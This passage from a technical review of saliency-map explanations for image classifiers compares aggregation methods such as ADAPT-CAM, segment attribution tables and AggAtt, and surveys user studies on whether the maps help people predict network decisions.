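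The trade-off still helps in choosing a method. Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing for finding out why a network misclassified an image, and more for discovering general patterns in the data. Averaging across images is also better suited to finding general patterns.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) argue in *Sampling Matters in Explanations* that the altered copies of an image used for averaging gradients should resemble natural images. They delete random pixels instead of adding noise, and they found that deleting 60% to 80% of them worked best. This gives only limited support to training-set averaging, which uses only real images. They tested 100 images and scored each map by its mutual information with the image, meaning how much one reveals about the other, and a map can reveal a lot about the image without describing the network.

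Taken literally, their theory also implies that the best samples come from the distribution of natural images itself. This is wrong, because pixel gradients averaged over that distribution would give the same map for every image, and such a map has no mutual information with the image. The error arises because their derivation maximizes an upper bound on the mutual information instead of the mutual information itself. In practice, their method avoids this problem by altering the image that the map explains.

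### Combining several methods for one image

In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) average saliency maps over methods instead of images. For each image, they compute maps with several methods and look for the weighted average with the lowest infidelity, sensitivity or sum of the two. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

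Their main result explains when averaging helps. For infidelity and similar squared-error measures, the error of a weighted average of maps equals the average error of the individual maps minus a term for how much the maps differ. Suppose removing a patch lowers the output by 2, and two maps predict 4 and 0. Both have a squared error of 4, but their mean is exactly right. If the maps predict 3 and 5, both are too high, so their errors do not cancel. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, and their mean prediction of 4 has a squared error of 4, which is lower than the average of 5 but higher than the first map's error.

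The experiments with faithfulness combined seven methods on five networks, using ImageNet images. Decker and colleagues chose the weights with 50 random perturbations per image and tested them with 200 new ones. On three of the networks, the infidelity was:

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Weights chosen for low infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
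| ResNet-18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| DeiT (a transformer) | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |

The plain average was worse than the best single method on all five networks, by both infidelity and faithfulness correlation. Only the average with optimized weights beat the best single method on both measures. Harmonization and training-set averaging use plain averages, so by analogy we shouldn't expect averaging alone to make their maps more faithful.

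The optimized maps also did well when Decker and colleagues replaced pixels with zeros or the image mean instead of blurring them. But a good result on one faithfulness test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In a further experiment, Decker and colleagues removed the 20% of pixels that each map scored highest and measured how much a ResNet-18's confidence fell. It fell less with the maps optimized for low infidelity than with guided backpropagation alone (a score of −4.50 against −4.86, where lower is better). The maps optimized for low sensitivity did best, with −5.48.

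Decker and colleagues combine maps that all describe one image, so their work, like the proof by Bhatt and colleagues, is only a limited analogy for averaging across images. They also warn that a weakness shared by all the methods carries over to the combination, which is the same problem of shared bias.

For each method, the best weight varied greatly between images, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. This suggests that using the same weights for every image makes the maps less faithful than they could be. Some of the variation may be noise, because the weights were chosen with only 50 perturbations. The weights also apply to methods rather than channels.

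### Weights adapted to each input

*One Size Doesn't Fit All*, from November 2026, makes the case against fixed settings directly. Its method, ADAPT-CAM, calculates several parameters separately for each image. It reduces the weight of a channel if the gradients change quickly around the image's activations, since such gradients are less reliable. With $E_k$ for the sum of the squared derivatives of channel $k$ and $Q_k$ for a measure of how fast they change, the reduction factor is approximately

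$$\Big(1 + \lambda\, \frac{Q_k}{E_k}\Big)^{-p}$$

Both $\lambda$ and $p$ depend on the image. ADAPT-CAM also gives more weight to activations that stand out from their neighbours, ignores negative derivatives and weakens the less important channels. The final map is a weighted sum of the feature maps, as in Grad-CAM.

The ImageNet evaluation used 500 images and added two tests, average drop and average increase, to the insertion and deletion tests. Average drop is the percentage by which the class probability falls when the network is given only the highlighted part of the image. Average increase is the percentage of images for which the probability rises instead.

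| Network | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Average drop | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM | 0.517 | 0.097 | 52.8% | 10.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM++ | 0.578 | 0.094 | 38.9% | 18.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | ADAPT-CAM | 0.582 | 0.089 | 16.8% | 34.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.508 | 0.093 | 54.1% | 7.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM++ | 0.506 | 0.122 | 41.2% | 10.4% |
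| ResNet-50 | ADAPT-CAM | 0.530 | 0.084 | 19.1% | 25.8% |

These results could count against fixed weights, because ADAPT-CAM did better than Grad-CAM on every measure. Both networks have global average pooling and a linear head, so if the Grad-CAM maps explain logits, the Grad-CAM rows also give the results for training-set averaging.

The advantage is large only for average drop and average increase, though, except on two transformers, where ADAPT-CAM also had clear leads in deletion (for instance, 0.352 against 0.585 for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16). The standard errors for insertion are about 0.012, so ADAPT-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM++ in insertion on DenseNet-121 is negligible. Average drop can improve simply because a map highlights more of the image, since the network then receives more of it. The example maps in the paper look compact, but ruling this out would require comparing the highlighted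 areas.

ADAPT-CAM differs from Grad-CAM in many ways besides adapting to the image, so the comparison can't tell us which difference matters. The paper addresses this by fixing one parameter at a time, using DenseNet-121 and 250 images:

| Version | Insertion | Deletion | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ADAPT-CAM | 0.674 | 0.106 | 10.9% |
| $p$ fixed at 1 | 0.664 | 0.125 | 12.6% |
| $p$ fixed at 0.1 | 0.645 | 0.142 | 14.3% |
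| $\lambda$ fixed at 1 | 0.651 | 0.128 | 15.4% |

Every fixed value did worse, but the values may have been poor choices. In a separate analysis of 200 images on the same network, ADAPT-CAM's values of $p$ had a mean of 0.785 and a standard deviation of only 0.007, so fixing $p$ at 0.785 would hardly have changed any map. The losses at 1 and 0.1 therefore show that the value of $p$ matters, but they are almost no evidence of whether it should vary between images. The average $\lambda$ was 0.13, far from the fixed value of 1. It varied much more between images than $p$ did, so adapting it may help, but a fair test would have used the best fixed value.

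None of these experiments kept the channel weights fixed across images. Since ADAPT-CAM ends with one weight per channel, an experiment could average those weights over the training images of a class and apply the averages to new images. If the averaged version did as well as the original, the gains would come from the formula for the weights. Clearly worse results would be evidence against fixed weights.

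### An experiment on averaging itself

A test of faithfulness should use a network whose Grad-CAM weights vary, such as VGG-16. It would compare maps that use each image's own weights, harmonized maps, and maps that use training-set averages, all on the same new images. These methods score feature vectors, so the test can set vectors in the chosen layer to zero and record the change in the logit. This avoids black squares in the image and the mismatch between logits and probabilities, but a layer with missing vectors may also be unlike anything in training.

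The comparison should include single and joint removals and use the best constant factor for each method. It should also include maps with random fixed weights, to show how much of a good result comes from the feature maps alone. Splitting the results by feature would show where averaging helps. Averaging should help for features that have a similar effect in every image, but not for those whose effect depends on context or whose gradients cancel.

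Networks with a known solution would give a further check. *AttributionLab* (2023) designs the network and the data together, so that one knows which features the network uses. With $a_j$ for the attribution of feature $j$ and $g_j$ for its true value, it measures precision and recall as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

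If $g_j$ is 1 for features the network uses and 0 for the others, precision is the share of the attribution that falls on used features. In these tests DeepSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, gave both positive and negative scores to pixels with similar colours and positions. Averaging over similar pixels would remove such contradictions, and the averaged score could be checked against the known solution. The tests could also include a feature that matters only beside another, like the wheel and the car body, to measure how much averaging reduces accuracy in that case.

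## Whether summaries over many images help people understand a model

People may still learn nothing from a map that does well on faithfulness tests. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reports that automated scores for saliency maps typically don't match the results of experiments in which people use the maps. We therefore need user studies to find out whether using many images has practical value. Harmonization and training-set averaging use many images to change the maps themselves, but one can also leave the maps unchanged and summarise them.

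### What people gain from maps of single images

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether saliency maps help people predict what a network will do. The 64 participants had technical backgrounds, and the network was a VGG16 that detects 20 kinds of object in everyday photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, participants predicted whether the network would report a cat (in half of the tasks) or a horse (in the other half). They also named features they thought the network was sensitive to.

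To help them decide, participants saw 12 similar training photographs with the network's result for each. Half the participants also saw a saliency map beside each example. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Independently of the maps, half saw the network's class scores, so there were four groups. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

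Participants who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for the others. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra photograph in 14. Class scores had no significant effect, and confidence was about the same in all four groups. On average, participants would have done better by always answering "yes", which would have been right 71% of the time because the network reported the animal, sometimes wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs.

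Across all groups, participants were right about 79.4% of the photographs in which the network correctly found the animal. They did worse than chance when it missed an animal (36.7%) or reported one that wasn't there (46.9%). Participants with maps appear to have scored 43.8% and 49.2% on these two kinds of mistake. If so, nearly all of the maps' benefit was on photographs the network got wrong, especially those where it missed an animal. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't allow firm conclusions about each type of result.

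The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or outlines, made up 83.9% of the features participants named with maps and 54.6% without. People without maps more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background. But noticing a feature doesn't tell a person how much it matters. The map of one photograph doesn't show whether the score would fall by 0.1 or by 0.6 without the cat's nose, or whether the nose matters as much in the next photograph. Alqaraawi and colleagues therefore recommend adding a global measure of how sensitive a class is to a feature.

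Later studies have had similarly mixed results. Müller reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these 47, 55.3% found benefits, 70.2% found null effects and 29.8% found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can have several results. Maps helped most consistently with detecting biases, such as a network's reliance on something in the background. They did not help people understand why a network confuses two similar classes.

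Müller also reports that, in interviews, AI developers found an apparent problem in a few maps and then stopped looking for others. Summaries might reduce this risk. A few maps can also leave it unclear whether the problem affects the whole dataset. The review doesn't show whether summaries help, because it excluded global explanations.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which a control group saw maps that highlight whatever stands out in the picture, regardless of the network. This group was worse at predicting the network's decisions than people who saw no maps. The result is a reason for caution about averaged maps, which can highlight a feature in an image where it had no effect on the decision.

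### User studies from 2025 and 2026

No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare maps of single images with a summary of maps over a dataset. Recent studies come close in different ways:

- The 43 participants in *MorphoSHAP* (2026) compared four kinds of heatmap, one image at a time.
- For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated maps of single images for trust and for how well they explained the decision.
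- Participants in *DEXTER* (2025) rated written reports about a whole network for signs of gender bias, but the reports had no competition from saliency maps.
- *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) has usable data from 196 people, but one group received local and global explanations together, so we can't separate their effects.

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. Its method finds the few features that suffice to reproduce a prediction and uses all of a class's correctly classified training images to set a threshold for each feature. It then blurs parts of an image to find a region that, when blurred, pushes the feature below its threshold. The 465 participants studied example images with explanations, then predicted the network's output for new images without explanations. The table shows their accuracy relative to people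 who had no explanations. ACE and CRAFT are earlier methods that also look for visual concepts recurring across images.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control maps | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic was significantly better than every alternative on the first task, which tests whether people can detect a bias, and better than ACE and CRAFT on the second. No explanation helped on the third, which concerns the network's mistakes. The results for ACE and CRAFT suggest that drawing on many images isn't enough to make an explanation useful. The study doesn't test summaries of saliency maps, because participants saw each explanation as a picture beside a single example.

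The design used by Alqaraawi and colleagues could be adapted to test this directly. One group could study 12 maps, and another could study a summary of maps from the whole training set. Both would then predict the network's output for the same new photographs. A third group could see harmonized maps of the 12 examples, to test whether consistency helps. Until someone runs such a test, we can only judge the existing kinds of summary by the information they preserve.

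### Averaging maps at fixed positions

The simplest summary is the average of many maps at each pixel. It makes sense if the images are aligned, meaning that a given position shows the same part of the object in every image. Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021), in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, apply it to wide-angle photographs of the retina:

1. Flip the images of right eyes, so that all eyes have the same orientation. Without this step, the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, appears twice in the average photograph.
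2. Compute a Grad-CAM map for each validation or test image that really shows the disease.
3. Multiply each map by the probability that the network gives the disease, because maps of doubtful cases are noisy.
4. Average the results at each pixel.

With $E_i$ for the map of image $i$, $\hat p_i$ for the probability and $n$ for the number of images, the summary is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat p_i\, E_i$$

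An image with a probability of 0.9 therefore counts three times as much as one with a probability of 0.3.

The network was a ResNet18 that detects three diseases. For glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, the average map was hottest around the optic disc. For retinal detachment, it was hottest in the upper outer part of the retina, where detachments are most common. But the detachment map also showed heat in the bottom right corner, which lies outside the retina and should contain no useful information. Someone looking at only a few maps could easily have dismissed this heat as noise. In a separate erasure test, the network still did better than chance when only the least important 5% of the image was visible, although this part shows no retina. Engelmann and colleagues say this could be a sign of an artefact in the data.

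Averaging gradients fails for ordinary photographs because a wheel can appear anywhere in them. The average would be a blurred patch that mostly shows where photographers usually place cars. Averaging also depends on position carrying information about the disease. The average for a disease includes only images of eyes with that disease, so it can't show what leads the network to diagnose it in healthy eyes.

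### Tables of attribution by named segment

If a feature can appear anywhere, one can collect attribution by name instead of position. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, call the result a segment attribution table. To make one:

1. Compute a saliency map for each image, using any method.
2. Use a segmentation model to mark named parts of the image, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark".
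3. Average the attribution over the pixels of each segment and drop the sign. With $A_p$ for the attribution of pixel $p$ and $|S|$ for the number of pixels in segment $S$, the score is

$$\left|\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} A_p\,\right|$$

4. Average the scores of segments with the same name over all images.

The last step has two versions. Relative aggregation averages only over images where the segmentation model found the segment. Absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts a missing segment as zero.

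Dropping the sign prevents evidence for a class in one image from cancelling evidence against it in another, but the table then doesn't show whether a segment raised or lowered the score.

In one experiment, Hinns and Martens trained a network on photographs of six actions, each in its typical environment, such as climbing on rock walls. They compared it with a network also trained on photographs of some of the actions in other places. For the three actions they show, the second network's tables showed more attribution to the person and generally less to segments such as rock and water. A user could learn from the tables that the first network relied heavily on the background, without having test photographs from other environments.

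*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) presents a method with a similar aim. The method matches regions across images to identify object parts, such as a bird's beak, and then searches for a small set of part-based explanations that covers the dataset. It doesn't require labeling the parts of every image by hand.

### A watermark that single maps can miss

Suppose a network recognises horses partly by a photographer's watermark, which appears in 20 of 100 horse pictures. Hinns and Martens cite a real case in which about 20% of the horse images in the PASCAL VOC training data had a watermark. In our example, the watermark's attribution is 8 in 15 of the marked pictures and 0 in the other five, where the horse alone saturates the output.

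A user who looks at three randomly chosen maps has a 61% chance of seeing no heat on a watermark. With ten maps, the chance is still 18%. A user who does see one hot watermark can't tell whether it is a rare accident or something the network does regularly. A table over all 100 maps gives a clearer answer:

| Segment | Images with the segment | Mean where present (relative) | Standard deviation where present | Mean over all images (absolute) |
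|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 20 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Mane | 100 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Legs | 80 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Relative aggregation ranks the watermark first, so the user can see that it usually has a strong influence when it is present. Absolute aggregation ranks it last, because most images don't have one. A user looking for shortcuts needs both the relative mean and the number of images it averages over. Averaging heatmaps at fixed positions would work less well if the watermark's position varied, because the average would spread the watermark's influence over several places.

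A network can rely on a segment in fewer images than the segment appears in. Geng and colleagues found a large gap of this kind for internal features. In one class, a feature passed its threshold in 78.1% of the images but was among the features needed to reproduce the prediction in only 10.0%.

Hinns and Martens tested their tables by adding a watermark to a random corner of some zebra pictures and training networks to tell zebras from horses. They varied the share of zebra pictures with a watermark, and made the tables from test pictures that all had one. When the share was about 15% or more, the tables clearly showed that the watermark was influential. Accuracy on clean and marked test pictures stayed similar until the share passed 25%, when the difference was 3.6 percentage points. With more watermarks in the training data, the difference grew to 50 points, which means that the network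 called every unmarked picture a horse.

The watermark's appearance alone can't explain the rise in attribution, because all the networks processed the same test pictures. But accuracy is a crude check on whether the tables were right at 15%, because a watermark can raise the zebra logit without changing the predicted class. Comparing the logits for the clean and marked versions of each picture would have measured directly how much the networks relied on the watermark.

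The experiment was also easier than a real search for shortcuts because Hinns and Martens had told the segmentation model to look for watermarks, and every test picture contained one. The method fails if the segmentation model misses or mislabels the feature, or if nobody thinks to ask for it. It also can't assign attribution to properties such as lighting, which have no segment.

### Sorting maps by quality

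An average can hide the fact that a saliency method works well for most images and badly for the rest. AggAtt, by Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, sorts the maps before averaging them:

1. Combine four images into a 2 × 2 grid, and compute a map for the class of the image at the top left.
2. Score the map by the share of its positive attribution that falls on that image. If the top left has 6 units and the rest of the grid has 2, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. A uniform map would score 0.25.
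3. Repeat this for many grids and sort the maps from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Divide the sorted maps into groups, with small groups for the best and worst 2%, and average the maps within each group.

The averages are meaningful because the correct region is at the top left of every grid. The resulting row of heatmaps runs from the method's best cases to its worst.

In their strictest test, Rao and colleagues gave each image in the grid its own classification head, so that the other three could not affect its score. They put images of the same class at the top left and bottom right. The averaged Grad-CAM maps highlighted both, although only the top-left image could influence the score. Grad-CAM uses the same channel weights at every position, so it can't distinguish between them.

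Another method, RISE, masks random parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. Its maps were accurate for about half of the grids and noisy for the others. A single average over all grids would have mixed the accurate maps with the noisy ones, and a user who saw only accurate maps would have trusted the method too much.

AggAtt depends on these artificial grids. In ordinary photographs the object has no fixed place, so averaging would have the same problem as with other unaligned images. Even with grids, low scores are ambiguous if all four images can affect the output. If the map for one breed of dog highlights another dog in the grid, the method may be wrong, or the network may have used features of that dog. Separate heads remove this ambiguity, but they change the network. AggAtt is therefore more useful for choosing a saliency method than for understanding a particular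 network.

### Reporting the spread between images

Summaries of finished maps can include the variation between images as well as the average. Engelmann and colleagues suggest computing the variance or the interquartile range at each pixel. Suppose four maps cover the same four positions. If every map has a score of 1 everywhere, each position has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0. If each map instead has a score of 4 at a different position and 0 elsewhere, each position still has a mean of 1, but the standard deviation is 1.7. In the first case the network uses the whole region in every image. In the second it uses one small spot that moves between images, as it might for a lesion that can occur anywhere on the retina.

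Training-set averaging removes this information before it makes any map. The two-image examples from earlier show the difference. In images A and B, the head computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(F_1 + F_2 - 1)$, and in images C and D it computes $|F_1 - F_2|$. The scores are for $F_1$, before any ReLU on the map:

| Images | Scores from each image's own gradient | Mean | Standard deviation | Scores from the averaged gradient |
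|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| C and D | 0.9 and −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0 and 0 |

In both pairs, only the summary of finished maps shows that the feature's score differs between the images. For C and D, that summary also keeps a feature that cancels out when the gradients are averaged.

A large spread in a feature's scores can come from context dependence or an artefact, so a user still has to remove the feature from some images to find out which. The images with the highest and lowest scores are the best to test, because the feature's effect on the network's output is most likely to differ between them. Testing a few images takes much less work than inspecting every map.
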